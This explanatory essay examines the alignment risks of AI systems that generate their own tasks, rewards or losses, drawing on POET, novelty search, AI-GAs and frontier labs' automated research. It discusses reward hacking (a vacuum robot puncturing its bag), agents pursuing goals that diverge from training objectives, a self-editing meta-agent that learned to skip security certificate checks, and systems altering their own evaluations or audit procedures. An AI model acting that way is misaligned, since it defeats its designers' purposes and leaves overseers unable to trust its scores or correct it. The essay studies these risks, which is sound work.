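# The alignment risks of AI systems that generate their own training objectives

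## What it means for an AI system to generate its own training objective

A training objective is the signal that determines how a machine-learning system changes as it learns. In the simplest case, a programmer writes a loss function, a formula that expresses the system's mistakes as a number, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters until that number is small. In reinforcement learning, the programmer instead writes a reward function that scores the system's actions, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that scores higher. A set of tasks with a pass mark can also serve as a training objective, as can a rule that keeps some variants of a program and discards the rest.

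For most of the field's history, people wrote training signals by hand. They often wrote them badly, but a person had chosen the objective and others could look it up. Some systems now produce part of the signal themselves. A generated objective is a task, reward, loss or selection rule that comes from an AI system or an automated search rather than a person. Proponents of "AI-generating algorithms", which automate the design of learning systems, think open-ended progress needs such objectives, while critics expect people to lose control over the results. Both the benefits and the risks depend largely on which part of training people have handed over.

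### Four places where a system can take over

The literature on open-ended search contains simple examples of each handover. Open-ended search is search that keeps finding things that are new to an observer and worth learning from. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mentions all four methods below.

A system can generate its own tasks or environments. POET, a method from 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated walking robots while training the robots to cross them. People wrote the reward for walking, but the courses POET generates affect what the robots learn from it. The same reward for moving forward teaches a different gait on a flat course than on one full of gaps.

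The reward or grade can also come from a model. To build a preference model, researchers ask people to compare pairs of behaviours and train a network to predict which one a person would prefer. The network's predictions then serve as the reward for a different system. People supply the initial judgements, but the reward at each training step is a prediction of what they would prefer.

Letting an AI system set the loss or the update rule is a more fundamental change, because it affects how a system learns as well as what it learns from. In evolved policy gradients, a 2018 method, an evolutionary search proposes neural networks that serve as loss functions. Agents train by minimising these losses, and the search favours the losses whose agents perform well after training. This is meta-learning, which means learning the learning procedure itself.

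Novelty search partly hands over the criterion for selecting variants to the system. It keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already found. People write the measure of difference, but which behaviour scores well depends on the search's own past discoveries, so the target changes as the search continues. Hyperagents, a 2026 system discussed in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a full handover. Its "meta-agent" can edit both the agent that does the tasks and its own editing procedure.

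### From the intended goal to the agent's own goals

Ecoffet et al. distinguish three things that can differ from one another, and their scheme is useful here, though it needs one addition. The first is the "ideal objective", or intended goal, which is what the experimenter has in mind. It includes safety, since someone who sets out to build a capable system presumably wants to do so without causing harm. The second is the "explicit incentives", or outer objective, which is the pressure that the experimenter's algorithm actually applies. The third is the "agent incentives", or the agent's own goals, which are the ends that the resulting agents may pursue for themselves.

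Biological evolution is an example. Suppose somebody had run evolution to get beneficial general intelligence. The outer objective, to survive and reproduce, contains nothing about intelligence, but it still produced humans. Humans have their own goals, such as food and sex, which once served reproduction well but now often do not. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

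Problems can arise in the gap between the intended goal and the outer objective, or in the gap between that objective and the agent's own goals. The first gap allows reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The second gap is harder to notice, because an agent can score well throughout training while pursuing a different goal that happens to coincide with the objective in training.

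The addition is the generated objective, which belongs between the outer objective and the agent's own goals. As long as people write the incentives, the outer objective trains the agent directly. Once a system generates them, the generated objective does the training and the outer objective only judges what comes out. (Hunger is an awkward case. Ecoffet and colleagues count it among an agent's own goals, but insofar as hunger teaches an animal what to eat, it also works as an objective that evolution generated.)

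### The two-level problem, with numbers

The relation between the two objectives fits in one line. Let g be a generated objective and let p(g) be the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that results from training on g. Let F be the outer score and G the set of candidate objectives. The search looks for

> ĝ = argmax F(p(g)), over all g in G

that is, the candidate whose trained policy gets the highest outer score. There is one optimisation inside another here. The inner one is ordinary training, which pushes the policy to do well on g and makes no use of F. The outer one compares finished policies by F and keeps the objective that produced the best of them. Evolved policy gradients match the formula closely, with the neural loss as g and the agents' performance as F.

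The intended goal does not appear in the formula. If U measures how well a policy serves that goal, people want U(p(ĝ)) to be high, but the search achieves this only to the extent that F tracks U. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that assumes this difficulty away by giving a learned controller an exact specification of the ideal objective and training it to output incentives that lead agents to that objective. The experiment would test whether anyone can steer such a search even with a perfect specification, though they concede that it would leave open how to turn an experimenter's unwritten wishes into code.

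Their vacuum cleaner can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. The room has 100 grams of dirt on the floor and some vases, and each robot cleans for an hour. Rewards A and B are the original candidates, and C is added later.

| Candidate reward | What the trained robot does | Dirt through the intake | Dirt gone from the floor | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one point per gram through the intake | Punctures its bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly | 400 g | 40 g | 0 |
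| B: one point for each gram by which the floor gets cleaner, minus one for each gram by which it gets dirtier | Cleans every corner at speed | 95 g | 95 g | 2 |
| C: as B, minus 20 points per broken vase | Cleans, but steers wide of the vases | 90 g | 90 g | 0 |

Let F be the weight of dirt removed from the floor, which someone measures once at the end. Then F(p(A)) = 40 and F(p(B)) = 95, so the search keeps B. Robot A collected 400 points from its own reward and robot B collected only 95, but F does not count those points, so the reward hack does not help A get selected.

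If C is added, its robot scores 90, which is less than 95, so the search still keeps B, although the owner of the vases would much prefer C. F is the wrong measure for finding the better candidate. Adding or rewriting candidates changes which policies the search can choose from, but not what F measures.

Changing F, by contrast, can change which reward wins, and therefore how every robot trained on it behaves, even when the candidates stay the same. If F becomes the reading on the intake meter, the scores are 400, 95 and 90. Reward A wins, and every robot that trains on it learns to puncture its bag. If F becomes dirt gone minus ten points per broken vase, the scores are 40, 75 and 90, and C wins.

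So a person who keeps control of F has considerable influence, even if they can't read any of the candidate rewards. But F only compares behaviour under test conditions. In a room without vases, the robots from B and C would behave alike and get the same marks under any of these scores, including the one that penalises breakage. The search would then choose between B and C by luck, and the owner would only find out which it had kept once the robot was working at home.

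A system that can edit F has the opposite problem, because its higher scores are no longer evidence of improvement. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what the criteria measure. In the example, switching from weighing the floor to reading the meter raises the winning score from 95 to 400, even though the floor gets dirtier.

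### Control, auditability and stability

Three properties are at stake when people hand over part of the objective, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Specification control is people's ability to decide, and later correct, what training pushes a system towards. In the vacuum cleaner example, people have this control if they choose F and can replace it after the first vase breaks. Being able to correct an objective matters at least as much as choosing it, because people often learn what they left out by watching a system optimise it.

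Auditability is people's ability to read an objective, predict what it rewards and trace where it came from. Reading is the easiest of these when the objective is written in words. Anyone can read reward A, but many readers would approve it without thinking of a punctured bag. A loss function in the form of a neural network is harder to audit because it has no sentence to read. For systems that revise themselves repeatedly, Pu and colleagues also ask for records that let reviewers identify what each update changed and why the system accepted it. They add that a system that can modify its auditing or rollback procedures could also undermine this oversight.

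Value stability is whether dispositions that people checked at one time still hold after further self-directed training. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents that suggests how they can change. Researchers inserted tasks with self-signed security certificates into the benchmark that guided the system's evolution, and the meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks on secure web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark. A security review done before the researchers inserted the tasks would soon have been out of date. One bad line in an agent's instructions is only loosely a "value", but it still led to insecure code after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

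Classifying a system requires asking what it generates, what stays fixed, who can read the generated part, and what happens as the system changes. In evolved policy gradients, the search generates a loss, while the tasks and the measure of performance stay fixed. Nobody can read the loss like a formula, but researchers can probe it and rerun the fixed measure on any new loss the search finds. The answers are much less clear for a large language model that helps build its successor.

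### How close frontier practice is

The leading laboratories now report that AI does a substantial part of their research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, says "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. According to the explainer, some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously.

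The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set research priorities, choose which findings to follow up, and make decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

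These claims are about who does the work, and neither company says that an AI chooses what its models train towards. In the formula, people still choose F, but it is less clear who produces g. Research code can include the graders, test environments and reward functions for the next model, and an agent that drafts one of these under supervision has generated part of a training objective. A percentage of tasks led by AI does not show whether those tasks included writing graders or only other code, such as plotting scripts.

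Outside evidence from November supports the same conclusion, but less certainly than its headline number suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*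 (2026) discloses.

Anthropic's own language changed a few days later, when it declared in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI-driven research doubles the pace of capability progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its work. This would make the work harder to audit, and it can happen even while people still formally approve every objective.

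In the most recent statement, from 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models building their successors still need people to step in and to understand the work, though he thinks this could soon change. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that the company will now wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

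## Why proponents say progress needs generated objectives

People at the large laboratories still decide what a model trains towards. Some researchers think this will eventually hold progress back. They doubt that anyone can write down in advance the tasks and rewards that would lead from today's systems to far more capable ones, so they want the systems to generate their own.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

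In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune contrasts two routes to general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. On the "manual" route, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time, such as memory modules and exploration methods, and somebody later works out how to combine them. Clune thinks people underestimate how hard combining them will be, because there may be hundreds of parts, they affect one another, and the notable attempts he knew of had combined only about six to thirteen. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts simple and learns as much of the machine as possible, including the parts that researchers now design by hand.

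The proposal has three "pillars". The first is automated search for neural network architectures. The second is meta-learning the learning algorithms, which includes learned losses and update rules. The third is automatically generating learning environments. Clune counts the reward function that defines success as part of the environment, so under this pillar the system generates most of its own objective. He considers this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

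Clune's main argument comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program sight directly. They then designed feature detectors by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole vision systems from data, and these worked better. By 2019, automated searches had found network architectures that beat the best human designs on standard image benchmarks. Clune expects the remaining hand-designed parts of AI systems to be automated too.

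The trend he describes is real, but it is a trend in solutions, not objectives. The vision systems that replaced hand-designed features still learned to match labels people supplied, and the architecture searches still ranked candidates by their accuracy on benchmarks people chose. In the notation used earlier, F did not change. The history of computer vision therefore gives little support for extending the trend to objectives.

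Clune also appeals to Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm that produced the human mind. He therefore calls the learn-as-much-as-possible approach the only one "that we are certain can work". Evolution is good evidence that such a process can succeed given a planet and billions of years, but whether anyone can reproduce it on affordable computers is, as Clune says, an open question. Evolution's success also doesn't rule out other approaches.

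His remaining argument draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that, in the long run, simple methods that can use huge amounts of computing power tend to perform best. An AI-GA would need an extraordinary amount of computing power, but could use it as soon as it became available. The same is true of large language models trained on human writing, however, and these have driven most of the recent progress. Sutton's observation therefore supports methods that scale, whether people or the systems themselves write the objectives.

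On balance, Clune thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual route to produce general AI first, but he has "high uncertainty" about this and thinks either could do so. He expected manually designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term. He argues that even a 1–5% chance of an AI-GA getting there first would justify a corresponding share of research money.

### Why an ambitious objective can mislead a search

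Clune's view of learning environments draws on an older argument about search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, propose that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps needed to reach them. A search that rewards progress keeps an intermediate step only if it scores better than what came before. But the "stepping stones" to a distant goal often look nothing like the goal, so the search discards them.

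They call this problem deception. Suppose somebody tries to evolve a two-legged robot that walks by rewarding each candidate for how far it gets. Early candidates all fall over, so the search favours the ones that fall the farthest, but getting better at falling forwards doesn't bring them closer to walking. Clune borrows a more extreme example from the same pair, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests and gets no useful signal.

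Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with a fixed goal either gets stuck, because the goal is deceptive, or reaches the goal and stops innovating.

Part of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by picking the ones they liked and building on one another's results. Users ended up with recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly did not resemble them. When researchers later set the finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not evolve them effectively. (Picbreeder had no overall target, but it did have people judging every step, so it is weak evidence for taking people out.)

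Lehman and Stanley ran a cleaner test in a maze, comparing goal-based search with novelty search, the method they developed. A small neural network steers a simulated robot from a start point, and evolution modifies the network. Goal-based search rewards robots for ending close to the exit, while novelty search ignores the exit and rewards them for ending somewhere new. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes mazes with several dead ends. If a dead end is right beside the exit, a robot in it scores well on closeness and any robot that backs out scores worse, so goal-based search tends to get stuck there.

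*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes the original experiments, in which novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer attempts than goal-based search. A later rerun, *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), used three mazes and 50 runs per method. On the medium maze, goal-based search succeeded in all 50 runs but took about twice as long as novelty search. On the hard maze, goal-based search never succeeded, and novelty search did far better. On a "super-hard" maze, goal-based search failed in all 50 runs, while novelty search reached the exit in 14, after an average of 345 generations.

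So a search rewarded for getting closer to the exit can fail completely where one that ignores the exit sometimes succeeds. But novelty search also failed in 36 of the 50 super-hard runs, and Lehman and Stanley say it is not a panacea. The maze also suits novelty search because the walls limit where it can stop, so a search that keeps trying new places has a decent chance of hitting the exit. In an open field, it could keep finding new places to stop forever.

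People also kept more control in this experiment than the phrase "abandoning objectives" suggests. They defined a robot's behaviour as its position in the maze rather than, say, the pattern of its turns. They kept the exit as the signal to stop, since the search could not have detected success without it.

### Open-endedness and superhuman AI

Google DeepMind researchers later made a stronger claim about much larger systems. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, begin with a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts, which might be aircraft designs, proofs or game strategies, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer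 if it meets two conditions:

> Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
>
> Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

The definition requires that there always be something harder to predict further ahead (novelty), and that seeing more of the series always help the observer predict it (learnability). A television showing static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned that the screen is random, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition also depends on who is watching. Aircraft designs that teach an engineering student something would be incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a sufficiently advanced alien.

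Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system has to produce things that are new to us, because by definition it can do a wide range of things at a level no human can match. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot do this indefinitely, since an observer who had fully learned the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They also think it unlikely that anyone will collect a dataset that teaches discovery itself, because people seldom record in enough detail how ideas develop. They conclude that the system will have to keep gathering its own evidence, much as scientists do, and they think language models can guide this search towards things that humans find interesting.

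Hughes and colleagues describe what a superhuman system must be able to produce, but they leave open who writes the objective it trains on. Their first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that the players could learn from. Yet its reward was for winning at Go, a game whose rules people had fixed long before. Only its opponent changed during training, because AlphaGo played against itself. Hughes and colleagues treat it as open-ended but narrow, since a program can't learn other subjects, such as chemistry, by playing Go.

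The proponents' broader examples eventually stop producing novelty. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, began to plateau after about a month of training. Proponents expect POET to stop producing novelty too, once its agents can cross every possible terrain.

Proponents also think that open-ended systems will be hard to steer, because these systems are unpredictable by design and often lack a well-defined objective that people could modify. Keeping people informed is, in a sense, part of the definition of open-endedness, because if humans can no longer understand what a system makes, it is no longer learnable or open-ended for them.

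### How POET builds its own curriculum

POET is the best place to see what generated tasks can do, because the experiments compare them directly with the alternatives. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, train simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own walker, which a small neural network controls. The reward at each time step is the same on every course:

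> 130 × forward movement − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor torque, or −100 for a fall

The process starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four operations.

1. **Mutation.** Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change some of its numbers. It might widen the gaps by 0.4 units or raise the stumps by 0.2.
2. **Filtering.** POET tries an existing walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among those that pass, it gives priority to the courses least like the ones it already has.
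3. **Training.** Every walker practises on its own course. POET tries many small random variations of the network and shifts it towards the ones that score well.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests whether a walker from another course does better than the resident one, either immediately or after one training step. If so, a copy takes over.

POET's results depend on transfer, the copying of walkers from one course to another. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. A copy was moved to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble. After several hundred rounds, it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of further training, the original walker reached only 309. Across three runs, each with roughly 19,000 attempts to replace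 a walker, about half the attempts succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

They then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same training algorithm. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The reward looks sensible, but it was again deceptive, because the walkers learned to go forward until they met an obstacle and then stand still, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

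A fairer comparison is with a hand-made curriculum, which starts on flat ground and gradually makes the course more like the target. Wang and colleagues gave this curriculum as much training as POET had used on the sequence of courses leading to that target. Agents trained on the curriculum often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty categories but fell well short in the other two.

The comparison does not show that POET could reach a target someone picked in advance, because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues say POET cannot guarantee this. The training budget also covered only the successful line of ancestors, leaving out the computation POET had spent on branches that led elsewhere. Nobody could have known beforehand which branches those would be.

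### What Enhanced POET added

The original POET eventually ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the short list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that draws the terrain and can become more complex as the run goes on. This meant POET could no longer measure how different two courses were by comparing their stump heights and gap widths.

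Their solution was to compare how courses rank the walkers. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on both flat ground and gentle hills, but in the order C, B, A on stumps. If POET converts first, second and third place to 0.5, 0 and −0.5, flat ground and hills both give (0.5, 0, −0.5), so the distance between them is zero. Stumps give (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which is about 1.41 away. POET doesn't count the hills as new, even if they look different, because they favour the same skills as flat ground. In the original obstacle world, this general measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same variety of courses, but it works on terrain that nobody has described in advance.

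Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system eventually solved. The original POET stopped adding to this count after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET slowed slightly after 30,000 but was still adding to the count at 60,000. Its runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

They also repeated the comparison with other training methods on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. Given the same computation, two standard algorithms could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. A curriculum that gradually changed the terrain from flat ground to the full course also did worse on those later courses. POET uses one of the two algorithms for training, so its advantage came from the courses and transfers it adds.

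POET never changed the walker's reward or its body, and people wrote the test for difficulty and the rule for measuring novelty. Enhanced POET could draw far more varied terrain, but every course was still a strip of ground to cross from left to right. Wang and colleagues expect even this world to run out of possibilities eventually. In their 2019 paper, they suggested generating a separate reward function for each course as a natural extension, but left it for future work.

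### Does progress need generated objectives?

Proponents use "need" to make three claims of very different strength: that generated tasks help, that generated rewards help, and that no fixed outer objective can be enough.

There is good evidence that generated tasks help, at least in simulated worlds. POET solved courses that direct training and hand-made curricula could not, and AlphaGo's self-play is also a form of task generation. Clune also cites Generative Teaching Networks, which produce artificial training data for a second network. In one experiment, the second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, even though people could not recognise the artificial images. People had set the final test, which was to read real digits.

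The support for generated rewards is thinner. Novelty search, the clearest case, wins decisively in deceptive mazes. Hughes and colleagues also point to Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions as code and an evolutionary process improves them. Eureka taught simulated robots complex movements. These results show that a generated reward can beat a particular hand-written one, but not that it would beat the best reward a person could write after watching the first one fail.

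The claim that no fixed outer objective can suffice is much stronger, and the evidence does not establish it. In the maze experiment, the fixed rule "get close to the exit" did badly, but "go somewhere new" did better, and it is also a rule that people wrote and left unchanged. Evolution, the proponents' favourite example, also fits the claim poorly. Lehman and Stanley rightly stress that evolution does not aim at a final organism, but survival and reproduction determined what lasted throughout, and Ecoffet and colleagues treat them as its outer objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, did better with open-ended search than without it, but it was working to improve its results on a fixed test. Even Clune says that an AI-GA need not be open-ended, since someone could give it a fixed target, such as passing the Turing test, and let it stop there.

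A more modest version of the claim is still defensible. A fixed objective that measures distance to a remote goal is often a bad guide, and a search may do better with a fixed objective that rewards variety or learning. Clune admits he does not know what the reward for an environment generator should be. His most promising idea is to favour environments where agents make progress and where earlier learning helps. People could write that rule down and keep it fixed while the system generated everything beneath it.

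Recent progress in language models makes the strong claim even harder to defend. In 2025 and 2026, laboratories made large gains in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The program compares an answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the rule for awarding points stays the same. Hughes and colleagues had predicted that progress from scaling up models on passively collected data would soon plateau. The recent results do not contradict that prediction, because the models were learning from their own attempts, but they do show that models can improve substantially with a fixed reward.

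Both papers predate these gains, but their arguments suggest a reply. Clune expected training towards a chosen task to work when the learner already has most of the skill, and a language model that has read a great deal of mathematics starts fairly close. Hughes and colleagues could add that checkable problems resemble Go, because the fixed rule makes progress possible but also limits it to areas where someone can write a checker, which leaves out much of science. As models solve the existing problems, people or other systems also have to supply harder ones.

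This is a reasonable reply, but proponents who make it concede that fixed rewards can take a system a long way, and argue only that those rewards will eventually stop producing progress. The need for harder problems is also a reason to let systems generate tasks while humans keep control of the checker. POET and novelty search offer little guidance where no checker exists, because both worked in simulations where success was easy to measure.

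### Clune on the dangers

Clune wrote in his 2019 paper that the AI-GA approach makes AI research more dangerous, partly because an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence greater than our own. He thought a sudden jump was unlikely any time soon but possible, because a researcher might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and only realize it afterwards. People would also have less control over the system's values than if they had built it piece by piece, and they would probably understand less about how it worked.

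He was especially worried about competition inside the simulated world. If researchers copied the harsher parts of evolution, they might produce an AI with a talent for deception or violence, because those traits helped it survive. They might do this by accident, or knowingly if they believed that fierce competition was the faster route. Clune was also concerned that the simulated agents might suffer enormously if they could feel, since evolution had involved enormous suffering.

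He published his proposal despite these serious objections. He argued that technology does more good than harm, that society should know about the risks, and that people would pursue this route anyway if it was the fastest.

Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. His essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* gives three reasons for doing so. He says he has lost sleep over the question, and the essay does not play down the danger, but some of its reasons are stronger than others.

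He expects enormous benefits, including cures for all diseases, material abundance and nearly free personal education. If he is right about what superintelligence could do, these benefits would follow however people built it, and his 2019 paper describes another route that he considers safer and that might also lead to it. The benefits are therefore a reason to prefer self-improving AI only if it would arrive sooner and the time saved is worth the extra risk. The essay does not estimate either.

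He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. This may be true, but it doesn't settle when the technology will arrive. In 2019 he complained that hardly anyone was working on generated environments and asked the field to move a substantial part of its investment towards AI-GAs. If extra money and talent can bring the technology forward, holding them back can delay it and give safety researchers more time. The argument also depends on his company being more careful than its rivals. The essay promises to prioritise safety and to scale up the effort "as needed", but it names no test a system must pass and no result that would make the company stop.

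His last reason, and the easiest to check, is that open-ended search can look for failures as well as capabilities. Clune and his colleagues have built tools that do this. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates varied prompts designed to make a language model misbehave, so that developers can find weaknesses and fix them through training. This is useful because a search that rewards variety should find problems that a fixed list of tests would miss. But developers can run such tools on any model, so their usefulness is a better argument for building them than for building self-improving AI. The tools also need some way to determine what counts as a failure. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, a search for faults would pass robot B if nobody had specified that breaking vases was a fault.

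## Why critics expect people to lose control

In 2020, a year after publishing his proposal, Clune joined Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in asking whether anyone could control such a search. They describe the problem but don't claim to solve it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that the properties that define open-ended AI also make it risky.

### Setting incentives for a whole process

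Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the designer of an open-ended search can rarely reward the desired result directly, the way the designer of an image classifier can reward accuracy. The outer objective is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, who can change the rules companies work under but doesn't choose what the companies invent.

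They expect this indirectness to make safety harder, because a small change in the rules can have effects nobody could predict. Agents adapt to one another, chance events change the search's course, and old traits acquire new uses. But they also think open-ended searches may have regularities that people could learn to exploit. They suggest, for example, running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. Designers could predict roughly where a search was heading if the copies ended up in similar places, but otherwise a safety check on one run would be a poor guide to the next.

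### When departing from the objective is a good thing

Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what we value came from the gap between evolution's outer objective and humans' own goals. Reasoning first helped our ancestors survive, but it also let people question their desires and build institutions for purposes other than survival. A society that maximised reproduction would get rid of love, justice and creativity wherever they were inefficient.

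This reading conflicts with a common view of alignment, in which any gap between the training incentive and the agent's own goals is a fault. Its proponents often illustrate it with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns the planet's resources into paperclips even though it understands how trivial the goal is. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any ability could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, designers need to choose the right objective and make sure the agent sticks to it. But in the evolution example, the objective was crude, and things went well by our standards because humans did not stick to it.

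The conflict is smaller if alignment means serving the intended goal, because an agent could then depart from a badly chosen outer objective and still be aligned. But human evolution gives no reason to expect such departures to go in a good direction. We approve of our own departure from evolution's objective, but we judge it by values we acquired through that departure. An AI that had stopped serving its designers might approve of its new goals in the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, is a possible way out. If it is correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same morals as us. They note that philosophers dispute the view, and even if it is true, an agent could know what is right and not care.

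### Tame foxes and cane toads

Critics take their evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process mostly from biology. In the hopeful cases, people bred wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment produced tame foxes in only about 30 generations. In other cases, an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve and did great ecological damage.

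These cases differ in how much control people kept. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced, and they could select for tameness itself (F in the earlier notation) in every generation. Once the toads were loose, nobody chose which ones bred. So the foxes are evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced, provided they can observe the trait they care about and control reproduction. A laboratory that trains agents in a closed simulation and picks the ones to keep is in a similar position to the fox breeders, while an agent that changes itself while working on the open internet is more like the toads.

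Ecoffet and colleagues say the existing evidence does not settle whether people can reconcile creativity with control, and they offer few confident recommendations.

### A safety certificate that stops being valid

Sheth and colleagues adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires novelty and learnability. To illustrate these conditions, suppose a system designs a new cleaning product every day and an inspector tries to predict the designs. Her expected error, in points, equals how many days ahead she is predicting.

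On day 10, her expected error is 10 points for the day-20 product and 20 points for the day-30 product. There is always a later product that she would predict less accurately, so the system meets the novelty condition. By day 20, her expected error for the day-30 product has fallen from 20 points to 10. Seeing more products always improves her predictions, so the system is also learnable.

Sheth and colleagues then add safety. Let h(A) be the harm that product A does, let Mₜ be what the inspector knows on day t, and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. Her estimate of the risk is

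> Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and certification fails if there are days t < t′ < t* such that

> Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(A at t*) > ε

Suppose the limit is one poisoning per thousand homes. On day 10, the inspector estimates the risk at 0.2 poisonings per thousand homes for the day-20 product and 1.5 for the day-30 product. Her approval of the earlier product should not extend to the later one. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of alignment certification in much the same way, but they measure how badly a product fits human values instead of how much harm it does.

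The safety formula describes a milder problem than the one that worries critics. The inspector makes both estimates on day 10, so she already expects the day-30 product to be too dangerous and can refuse to approve it. It would be much worse if she also expected the day-30 product to poison 0.2 people per thousand homes, and it then poisoned 1.5. The critics mostly discuss surprises like this, which the formula does not cover.

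### Does novelty lead to danger?

Novelty alone does not make a system dangerous. AlphaGo is open-ended under the definition, but its Go strategies do not endanger anyone. Sheth and colleagues concede that failure of alignment certification is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because deriving it also requires a notion of human values.

The argument needs more than novelty, however. The system must also be able to make harmful products, which a system that only plays Go cannot do, and its search must keep a real chance of producing them as it continues. Two systems that design equally novel cleaning products could differ on this second condition. If each product independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisonous, there is a 63% chance of at least one poisonous product among the first 1,000. But if the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and better screening halves it with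 every product, the total chance never exceeds 0.2%, however long the system runs.

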